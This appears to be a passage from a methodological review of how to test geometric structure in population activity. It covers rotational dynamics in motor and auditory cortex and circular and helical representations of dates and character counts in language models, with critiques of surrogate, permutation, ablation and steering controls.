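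Li concludes that even the part of the rotations that correlations explain is still a hallmark of a dynamical system. This goes too far, because neurons driven by outside input could have the same correlations. The part of the fit that TNC surrogates reproduce could therefore come from either a dynamical system or outside input.

Li thinks the method is more useful for attributing a population pattern to one or more of the three covariances. For instance, if a fit rises sharply from TN to TNC surrogates, it depends on the covariance across conditions. However, the size of each contribution depends on the order in which the analyst adds the covariances. Adding conditions before neurons could give a different split, so a careful attribution would also use the combinations that the usual sequence skips.

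### Speech and the end of a sound

*Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (Stavisky, Willett and colleagues, 2019) used TME to test whether rotations also occur when people speak. Two men with paralysed limbs, T5 and T8, had electrodes in a part of the motor cortex associated with the hand. They heard one of ten short words and repeated it after a cue. The researchers analysed the 250 ms around when the men began to speak. They compared how well rotations fit the recordings with how well they fit 1,000 surrogates that kept the means and covariances across time, electrodes and words.

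In T5, the fit in the first six principal components had an R² of 0.61, significantly higher than in the surrogates. In T8, the R² was 0.15 and not significant. Activity after the spoken prompt, before the men repeated the word, also showed no significant rotation. This contrast is useful because the same electrodes and words produced different results at different stages of the task.

The result for T8 may reflect a weak signal. His electrodes had been in place for 34 months, compared with 14 for T5's, and he tended to speak quietly and less clearly. He also had poorer control of a computer cursor through his electrodes. Stavisky and colleagues favour this explanation. The result for T5 was significant, but it does not show what the rotation does. Damage to this part of the cortex spares speech, so its activity could be a copy of commands issued elsewhere.

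Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021), in *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, combined TME with a competing model of the mechanism. They analysed recordings of 2,343 neurons in three awake mice that heard 16 sounds. Many neurons became active when a sound stopped, and the path of the population's activity after a single sound looked circular on its first two principal components. Bondanelli and colleagues wanted to know whether these responses came from interactions between neurons or from each neuron independently.

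In their single-cell model, each neuron has a fixed response shape, and a sound changes only its size:

rᵢ(t) = rᵢ(0) Lᵢ(t),

where rᵢ(0) is neuron i's activity when the sound stops. In their network model, the neurons influence one another through a fixed set of linear connections. The single-cell model reproduced the response to one sound but not the relations between responses to different sounds. The network model reproduced both, and it fitted the real data significantly better than it fitted TME surrogates.

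The surrogates show that the network model's good fit isn't just a consequence of the covariances, and the single-cell model's failure is evidence against a specific alternative to the network account. About five components described 80 percent of the variance in the response to one sound, but all 16 sounds together needed about 60. With this much variety across conditions, a shared linear rule is far less likely to fit random data than in the example with two ellipses.

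### Small populations

Kalidindi and colleagues found that TME tests became unreliable with fewer than about 30 signals. They had wanted to test muscle activity and joint motion in a simulated arm, but the arm had only six muscles and four joint signals. When they reduced neural populations with significant rotations to the same number of signals, the rotations were no longer significant. A non-significant result for the muscles would therefore have been weak evidence that muscle activity lacked rotations.

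They instead drew 1,000 random sets of neurons, each matching the number of arm signals, and tested whether the arm's signals fitted a linear rule better or worse than these sets did. When the simulated arm had to hold still, the joint signals fitted a purely rotational rule about as well as the neurons did, while the muscles fitted it much worse. This comparison takes the number of signals into account, but it tests whether muscles rotate less than neurons rather than whether either rotates more than its covariances imply.

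The two-neuron example suggests one reason for the loss of power. With two random ellipses, a surrogate reaches an R² of 0.87 or more in about 7 percent of draws. If noise lowered a real oscillator's R² to 0.87, it could miss the usual 5 percent threshold. Adding neurons that carry the same two signals wouldn't help, because the surrogates would still consist of two ellipses. The test requires a population whose activity varies in many ways, which usually means recording many neurons, though many neurons don't guarantee such variety.

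### Lags, skewed firing rates and other missing features

The result can depend on which features the analyst chooses to treat as primary. For rotations, the most important feature that the surrogates leave out is a consistent lag between neurons. TME builds each surrogate from patterns that are one time course multiplied by one pattern across neurons. The covariance between neuron A at one moment and neuron B 50 ms later therefore equals the covariance between B at the first moment and A 50 ms later. If A always leads B in the recordings, the surrogates on average contain no such lead. Individual surrogates can still rotate, but in a random direction.

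Kalidindi and colleagues similarly describe TME as preserving the three covariances but not the interactions among them that rotation requires. This makes TME sensitive to rotation, but it also means the test doesn't address Lebedev and colleagues' objection that rotations reflect neurons responding in a fixed order. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron repeats the first one's activity a quarter of a cycle later. Two unconnected neurons that received the same external wave a quarter of a cycle apart would produce identical data, so any test would give them the same p-value as the oscillator.

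An analyst who regards such delays as a known, simple property could use surrogates that keep the joint covariance across neurons and time. The rotations in the data might then be no stronger than those in the surrogates. The covariance-matched permutation test that Michaels and colleagues used addresses this objection better because it preserves each neuron's typical timing. The two tests evaluate different hypotheses, and the motor cortex recordings passed both.

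TME surrogates are also Gaussian, so they can take negative values, which firing rates can't. Many neurons are nearly silent except for occasional bursts, whereas the surrogates vary symmetrically around their means. A test based on clusters or rare, large responses could reject the null model for this reason alone. The fit of a linear rule is less affected, because it depends only on products of pairs of values. Corrected Fisher randomization is safer for statistics sensitive to the distribution's shape, because its surrogates are built from real responses, but mixing many neurons together also makes their values more Gaussian.

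### Artificial networks that pass the test

Artificial networks, whose connections are known, show that a significant result falls well short of identifying a mechanism. Kalidindi and colleagues tested their simulated arm controllers, with and without recurrent connections, against TME surrogates, using both a purely rotational rule and an unconstrained linear rule.

| Network and task | Rotational rule, R² | p | Any linear rule, R² | p |
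|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, holding still | 0.55 | 0.001 | 0.83 | < 0.001 |
| Recurrent, reaching | 0.70 | < 0.001 | 0.83 | < 0.001 |
| Not recurrent, holding still | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Not recurrent, reaching | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The networks without recurrent connections passed the rotational test in both tasks, so we can't conclude from a significant rotation that connections within a population generate it. The unrestricted rule did distinguish networks with recurrent connections from those without, but only in one model of an arm, and Kalidindi and colleagues didn't propose it as a test for recurrence. For the recurrent network that held the arm still, the median surrogate had an R² of 0.27 for the rotational rule and 0.49 for the unrestricted one, so the covariances alone can explain about half of each fit.

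*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* reports a similar test on the 512 recurrent units that control a robot arm. The rotational fit was significantly better than the fits to 100 TME surrogates, though with 100 surrogates the p-value can't be below about 0.01. The analysis kept 30 principal components rather than the usual six, which gives the rotational matrix 435 free parameters instead of 15. Repeating the fit on each surrogate accounts for this extra flexibility, but the R² values aren't comparable with those from studies that kept six.

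The robot study also tested whether the controller depends on the rotation. It ranked the units by how strongly they contributed to the main plane of rotation and how closely their activity followed its phase, then cut the connections of the highest-ranked ones. This increased the arm's reaching error more than doing the same to randomly chosen units. The result suggests the controller uses the rotation, but the ranking favours units whose activity varies a lot, and removing such units might harm any controller. Cutting units whose activity varies as much but which contribute little to the rotation would be a fairer comparison.

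## Circles and curves for months and years in language models

Surrogates that preserve covariances are of little use for testing the circles that language models form for days and months, because similarities between the words may be enough to produce a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a curve for twentieth-century years in GPT-2. They also argued that larger models use the circles for calendar arithmetic.

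### How the circles came to light

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2's activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. If a model stores the day of the week in a plane, the dictionary should contain many vectors that lie in that plane and point in similar directions. They grouped the dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and ran PCA on the result. Three clusters, one each for days, months and years, showed them in calendar order. The ring usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the cluster was active.

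They then tested whether each feature splits into simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The separability index, which tests for independence, is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates at any rotation, a measure of how well one coordinate can be predicted from the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around some line. A feature that doesn't split should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. On a score that combines the two, days ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, years 15th and months 28th. Months ranked 105th when the indices were combined in another way.

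These ranks support the claim that the features are two-dimensional, but they are weak evidence that the features are circular. Seven tight clusters at random places in a plane would also have high mutual information between their two coordinates, because the first coordinate would usually identify the day, and the day would approximately determine the second.

### Replacing one day with another

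To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give.

The intervention on the two larger models had four steps:

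1. Run PCA on the activations at the day or month token and keep five components.
2. Fit a linear probe from these components to a unit circle, with day number a at (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7).
3. Replace the circle coordinates with those of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from the old answer to the new one.

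In early layers, this moved the preference almost as far as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

For weekdays, however, the probe could have created the circle. The averages for the seven days span only six dimensions after centring, and the probe can use five. If those five mostly separate the days, a probe for a circle with the days in scrambled order would still fit five-sixths of the variance on average. Swapping coordinates on the scrambled circle might then change the answer too, because it would also change the day represented in the input to later layers, so a scrambled circle would have been a useful control.

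A second version of the experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it used the plane from the dictionary clusters. Engels and colleagues had found that plane without day labels, so the probe had no spare dimensions in which to rearrange the days. They scored each intervention by the model's raw score for the old answer minus its score for the new one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the dictionary plane gave −2.01 and the ordinary probe gave −2.58. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the dictionary plane gave −2.32 and the probe gave 0.03. The plane therefore encodes which day it is, although the model may not depend on the days being arranged in a circle.

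### Why a yearly cycle gives a circle

Suppose the similarity of two months depends only on how many months separate them, counted the short way around the year. Each row of the Gram matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. It is the closed version of the Toeplitz matrix behind the arches, so its eigenvectors are exact sines and cosines. With similarity g(d) at a separation of d months, a wave with k cycles per year has the eigenvalue

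λₖ = Σ g(d) cos(2πkd/12), summed over d from −5 to 6.

The sine and cosine with the same k share this eigenvalue because the matrix is the same whichever month comes first. If the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, the first two components are a sine and a cosine of equal size, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

For example, let each month have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours, 0.25 with months two steps away, and so on down to 1/64 at six months. Centring removes the constant component and leaves these:

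| Cycles per year | Components | Eigenvalue of each | Variance explained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 4% |

Month number m lies at 0.575 × (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), which puts January at (0.50, 0.29), April at (−0.29, 0.50) and July at (−0.50, −0.29). Neighbouring months are 0.30 apart. Two principal components would explain only 18 percent of the variance in twelve unrelated vectors of equal length.

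The components with two cycles per year bend the ring out of its plane into a saddle, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) found that the representations of days and months in Mistral 7B move back and forth along the third component.

In an open sequence, the first two components no longer explain equal shares of the variance. If similarity halves with each step from January to December but December is no longer next to January, they explain 24 and 18 percent. The months then form an arch, with a gap of 0.79 between January and December. Years are also an open sequence, so they should form an arch too.

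### Predictions from word co-occurrence

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues connect this argument to text. They study word embeddings, which give each word one vector learned from the words that appear near it. The Gram matrix of these vectors approximates a table of co-occurrence,

M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

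where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur close together. The entry is positive if the two words meet more often than chance would predict. In Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on the time between them and falls off roughly exponentially. The theory therefore predicts a circle for months and an open curve for years.

Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of decay from Wikipedia and compared the predicted curves with word embeddings and with activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The predictions matched the shapes in both. In the word embeddings they also matched the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, though usually not their absolute size.

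*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports that months in 17 million words of Wikipedia have eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. These values roughly match a model in which similarity halves with each month of separation. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal, so real months aren't entirely interchangeable. "May" causes some of the asymmetry because it is usually a verb. Keeping only the 16 percent of its occurrences that looked like dates raised the cosine score of the paper's predictions from 0.90 to 0.96.

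Karkada and colleagues erased all information about how often pairs of months co-occur, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal, and how often they co-occur with each month is enough to reveal its time of year. Ten seasonal words restored the order of the months, whereas number words did not. Removing every sentence that mentions two months would therefore not rule out a statistical explanation for the circle.

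Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced the circle of months without a neural network. They cut Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 words each chunk contained, with one yes-or-no column per word. PCA on the twelve columns for the months gave a circle. An autoencoder that compressed all 10,000 columns into 1,000 numbers learned the same arrangement.

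As the number of dimensions in the autoencoder increased, however, the month vectors became orthogonal and the circle disappeared, while Roman numerals stayed in order. Co-occurrence can therefore explain the circle's shape, but whether a network keeps the circle also depends on how tightly it has to compress its inputs. Like tight compression, a penalty on large weights encouraged related words to share directions.

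### What the statistics leave unexplained

Some departures from the predicted curves also come from the text or from how models process it. The curve for years in word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses at unusual length. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations despite being a century apart. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, its activation in Gemma moves closer to the circle through the layers. Word embeddings give "May" the same vector in every context, so a theory of them can't describe this correction.

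The spacing of years is harder to explain. Modell and colleagues assume, rather than derive from text, that the cosine similarity of two nearby points on a curve is some function g(d²) of their distance d in the concept, such as the number of years between them. The squared distance between two unit vectors with this similarity is 2 − 2g(d²), which is about −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Distance along the curve should therefore be √(−2g′(0)) times the distance in the concept.

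In GPT-2, the order of the years along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. The spacing would be even if the similarity of two years depended only on the time between them. When Modell and colleagues measured time as log(2019 − year), using the year of GPT-2's release, the distances matched with a correlation of 0.99. They introduced this scale after a plain scale in years failed to match the distances, so it needs testing on a model with a different release year. Recent years may be farther apart because the training text distinguishes them in more detail, but these experiments don't test that.

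### Permuting the labels

A permutation test can check whether the days are in the right order. The test statistic is the length of the closed path through the average activations for the seven days, taken in calendar order. Seven labels have 7! = 5,040 arrangements, but a closed path has no first day and no preferred direction, so each path appears 7 × 2 = 14 times. That leaves 5,040/14 = 360 distinct paths. If the calendar path is the shortest, p is 1/360, or about 0.003, which is the lowest value this test can give.

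Running more shuffles doesn't strengthen the test for days of the week, because about three in 999 random shuffles will reproduce the calendar path by chance, which gives a p-value near 0.004. A search through 1,000 unrelated groups of seven items should also find about three in perfect order. Months provide a much stronger test because they have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 distinct paths, which gives a minimum p-value of about 0.00000005.

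*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed that calendar order gave the shortest path for every weekday ring fitted in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. These aren't independent confirmations, because the models learned from similar text.

The permutation test rejects the hypothesis that position is unrelated to the calendar. It doesn't identify where the order comes from, since a circle that comes from co-occurrence passes as easily as one the model learned for arithmetic. Points in calendar order along an open arch also pass, because the shortest closed path through them runs along the arch and then jumps back across the gap. Comparing the step from Sunday to Monday with the other six steps would test whether the ring closes.

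Surrogates that keep the similarities between months wouldn't settle the matter either, because if those similarities are circulant, the surrogates will contain the circle on average.

### Comparing candidate shapes

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares several shapes instead of testing for one. Each shape is represented by a rule for how far apart two labels should be. The table gives four of the paper's seven rules for dates, where δ is the difference between two dates as a fraction of the year.

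| Shape | Ideal distance | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | \|δ\| | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(π\|δ\|/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(\|δ\|, 1 − \|δ\|)) | 2 | 0 |
| Clusters | 0 for the same label, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |

For each rule, the method finds the linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that makes the distances between projected points best match the ideal distances. It then measures the error on held-out examples as the sum of squared differences between projected and ideal distances, divided by the sum of squared ideal distances.

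Tiblias and colleagues used prompts in which three people each did something on a different date. When the question was who did it first, a circle best fitted the activations at the final token in most models, and a circle with discrete steps fitted best in another. When the question was who was born in a particular season, clusters fitted best, even though the sentences with the dates had the same form. The shape therefore depends on the question as well as the word, so a single table of word co-occurrences can't explain it.

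The scores of competing shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated cross-validation and 500 rounds of resampling to rank them. They also ran a control with randomized labels, and the fit was much worse. Like the permutation test, this control shows that the activations contain the date, but it isn't evidence for any particular shape.

A projection fitted to labels can also make an open curve look closed. An open sequence contains many waves, and a weighted sum of them can approximate a yearly sine and cosine. Dates left out at random will tend to fit too, because they fall between dates used to fit the projection. Leaving out all dates from December and January would be a harder test, because the projection would have to join the two ends of the year without being fitted to them.

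### Whether the model calculates with the circle

The circle could arise from the training text because the model represents months by the words that appear near them. The model could also use the circle to calculate, adding six months by moving halfway around it. Both explanations could be true, since a model could learn the circle from text and then learn to use it.

Some circles arise without such statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the inputs had no correlations to copy, but the network still learned circles. Accuracy was 94 percent when they kept only the directions of the circles and 3 percent when they removed only those directions. They suggest checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. The circle of months does match, so corpus statistics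 are enough to explain it.

The most direct evidence on whether a model uses such a circle comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model combines the two inputs at the last token, in layer 18. If it combined them by rotating around a twelve-month circle, the circle should be present at that token and layer. Probes found a circle at the month's own token in every part of the network, but did not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle.

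The interventions are stronger evidence because they don't rely on finding a circle. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but copying them produced different numbers. Both would have the same position on a twelve-month circle, so the model must represent the ordinary sum at this stage. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, copying the activation produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases.

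The model does use circles for this sum, but their periods include 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the computation to 28 neurons, which the model also uses for ordinary addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent.

These results fit with the earlier intervention by Engels and colleagues. Changing the circle coordinates at the word "August" makes later layers process the prompt as if it contained another month. They can then convert that month to a number and add as usual, so the answer changes without any rotation around the circle. The two studies used different models, however, so Mistral 7B could still compute the answer in another way.

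Engels and colleagues had also suggested that the weekday circle is continuous, because "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. In this model, the weekday circle behaves like seven separate points, and the time of day is represented off the circle.

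Feucht and colleagues didn't study how Llama converts a sum of 14 into February. The circle for the answer appears in the layers after the sum, so the model could still use the twelve-month circle for that conversion.

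## Counting curves and tests of whether a model uses the shape

Language models also form curves for quantities that the text doesn't mention. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to compute how many characters the current line already holds, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. Researchers know the true count at every token, so they can change the model's internal count and check whether the line breaks move.

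### The curve for character count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. The researchers' first attempts with probes failed because they looked for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used a learned dictionary of features, similar to the one that revealed the circles for days and months, and found ten features that each responded to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlapped and grew wider at higher counts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

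For each count from 1 to 150, they then averaged the activations after an early layer, and they ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components explained 95 percent of the variance among the averages, though not among individual tokens, whose activations also reflect the rest of the text. The averages formed a curve that looked like a helix on the first three components and had a more complicated twist on the next three. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear readout doesn't imply that the counts lie on a straight line.

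### Why overlapping features look like a helix

Suppose each feature responds to the count c with a hill of width s around its preferred count, and the preferred counts are evenly spaced. Multiplying the responses at two counts and summing over the features gives a similarity of

g(c − c′) ∝ exp(−(c − c′)² / 4s²).

This depends only on the separation, so the components are approximately waves, as they are in the arches that ordered data produces. For hills with a standard deviation of 25 characters, the first three components complete about 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5 waves over 150 counts. Over the middle two-thirds of the range, the first component rises while the other two together trace one loop. In three dimensions this looks like one turn of a helix, even though each feature is only a hill.

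The hills also roughly reproduce the explained variance. When the hills have a standard deviation of 25, three components explain roughly 97 percent of the variance. With a standard deviation of 10, six components explain about 93 percent, close to the figure for Haiku. A helical plot and a small number of components are therefore weak evidence that the model uses a helical code.

The curve also has ripples: the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this with points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours. Representing them exactly takes many dimensions. Keeping only the five largest eigenvectors leaves a constant and two pairs of waves, and if the five eigenvalues are about equal, the similarity at angle θ becomes

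(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

This is 1 at zero, −0.25 at about 104 degrees and 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The ripples come from dropping the faster waves. In a simulation, 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest, and also formed ripples. Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as an optimal way to keep many values distinguishable in few dimensions. That may be why the model learns them, but the simulation shows that ripples can appear without counting.

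### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this subspace by setting the activations' coordinates in it to zero. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, but changed little otherwise. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same dimension.

In a second experiment, they used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. They subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

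A third test changed only the text. Some of the attention heads involved (components that move information between tokens) also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. The result supports the proposed account of how the model counts, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

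In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the line-breaking error, the number of characters by which the model's first predicted break misses the correct width. At a width of 150, removing the first three components of the count averages raised the error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.

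The random control is easy to pass, however, because a random three-dimensional subspace of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations contains on average less than 0.1 percent of their variance. A fairer control would remove three directions that carry as much variance but encode something else, such as position in the document. The Haiku result partly addresses this concern, because removing a generally important subspace should have harmed predictions of ordinary words too.

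Neither ablation tests whether the model uses the helix. Zeroing the subspace erases the count whether the values lie on a helix, on an arch or at scattered points, and replacing one average with another uses only the points themselves, not the curve through them.

### A helix that does not turn twice

Todd and colleagues also fitted a helix with coordinates cos(2πc/T), sin(2πc/T) and c/T to Llama's activations. To find the period T, they measured each count's angle on the first two components and fitted a straight line to the angles. This gave a period of 155 characters for averages that covered 150 counts.

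A fitted period near 150 is suspiciously close to the length of the data and is no evidence of a periodic code. The same procedure gives a period of about 170 characters for the hills with a standard deviation of 25, and about 184 for a random walk of 150 points. The hills don't fully reproduce Llama's results, since their third component goes up and down, whereas Llama's rises almost steadily.

Longer lines provide a better test, because a real helix should begin its second turn at around 155 characters. On counts from 20 to 150, the helix explained 69 percent of the variance of tokens in its three-dimensional space. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300, the figure fell to 18 percent, which they attribute to the missing second turn. Llama also breaks long lines less accurately, so its count may be poor in that range. Either way, the helix doesn't extrapolate beyond the original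 range.

Removing the three directions of the fitted helix had little effect on line breaks within the original range, although the error grew at larger widths. These directions come from probes and differ from the principal components whose removal hurt performance so much. A probe can therefore find a helix in directions that matter little to the model's performance.

### Training a model towards a helix

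Todd and colleagues then tested whether making the activations more helical would improve line breaking. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model, on lines of up to 150 characters. They trained one adapter on the correct line breaks and another only to move the average activation for each count towards its place on an ideal helix, with no feedback on the model's output. The errors below are averages over widths up to 300.

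| Model | Helix R², counts 20–150 | Helix R², counts 20–300 | Error in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.18 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 0.19 | 4.6 |
| Trained towards the helix | 0.93 | 0.34 | 7.3 |

Training towards the helix cut the error by almost half, which is impressive for a method that never used the correct output. However, the most accurate model was hardly more helical than the original. To find out how much the shape itself contributed, Todd and colleagues trained adapters on other targets:

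| Target | Directions trained | Error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal helix | Helix probes | 7.3 |
| The count as a plain number | Count probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle | The two circular probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | Count probe | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, spread out | Helix probes | 9.0 |
| The model's own averages, spread out | First three components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | Random three dimensions | 10.6 |
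| Ideal helix | First three components | 13.2 |

The helix in random directions is the most informative control. Training towards it produced 2.9 of the 6.2 characters of improvement, or 47 percent, although there was no reason to expect the model's count to lie in those directions. Every target in the table depends on the true count, so training towards any of them makes the early layers count more accurately. Improvement after such training is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the target shape.

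Training on the plain number achieved 90 percent of the improvement, which leaves 0.6 characters for the helix to explain. That difference is larger than the variation between training runs. The ideal helix also failed almost completely in the first three components, where the count curve is strongest. Tuning could be the cause, since a larger scale reduced the error there from 9.6 to 7.8 for the model's own averages, but the failure still counts against the ideal helix as a description of that curve.

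Todd and colleagues next copied the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one. The error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the activations.

The shape mattered more in their experiment on month arithmetic, where the targets were circles with periods suited to decimal numbers. Accuracy rose from 36 to 73 percent with ideal circles, but only to 46 percent with plain numbers. It fell to 28 percent with circles in random directions and to 10 percent when they assigned numbers to the wrong places on the circles. The control with misplaced numbers would also be useful for line breaking, because it keeps the shape but destroys the order.

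### Steering along a curve or a straight line

Another approach is to move an activation along the proposed shape and observe the output at every step. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

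They also fitted a curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs were from it. For a steered output p and the nearest point q on this second curve, the distance is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table gives the total of these distances along the path.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
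| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday and then to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words unrelated to the task became more likely than any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the curve only with a straight line, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the curve's shape from the effect of its closeness to real activations. The curve passes exactly through the average activation for every intermediate answer. Steering from Monday to Thursday therefore inserts typical Tuesday and Wednesday activations, which should produce normal outputs whatever shape connects them. They didn't test another path of equal length that stays equally close to real activations, such as one that visits the same averages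 in a scrambled order or joins them with straight segments.

Steering along the curve also replaced only the first 64 principal components of the activation, while straight-line steering replaced all of it. Some of the unnatural outputs could therefore come from losing the rest of the prompt's information.

Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse experiment is stronger because it doesn't impose the curve. They chose a sequence of normal outputs and, starting from the straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. The curve fit these paths with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the R² was 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

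In its summary of the work, Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls the match striking because the geometry of activations and outputs need not align. That is true in general, but the match is less surprising here because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model and the activations already encode the answer. A match would be more informative for an intermediate quantity such as the character count, which later layers still have to compare with the line width.

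### A use that depends on the shape

Unlike surrogate tests, interventions can show that a later layer uses a curve, but most of those described here would give similar results for any arrangement of the counts that keeps them distinguishable. The attention heads in Haiku that detect the end of a line provide evidence more specific to the curve's shape.

These heads compare the current count with the width of an earlier line. They multiply each representation by a learned matrix, then take the inner product. Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrices shift one curve along the other so that each count matches a slightly larger width, so the inner product is highest shortly before the line is full. Several heads use different shifts. One head alone would produce similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but together the heads distinguish the two cases. A random head in the same layer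 didn't align the curves in this way.

A pair of waves makes such a shift possible with a single matrix, because

cos ω(c + ε) = cos ωε · cos ωc − sin ωε · sin ωc,

and the sine follows a similar rule. The same matrix therefore shifts every count by ε. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a rippled curve doesn't generally allow this, and the curves from their simulation don't. The shift is thus better evidence for a wave-like code than the ripples or the helical plot.

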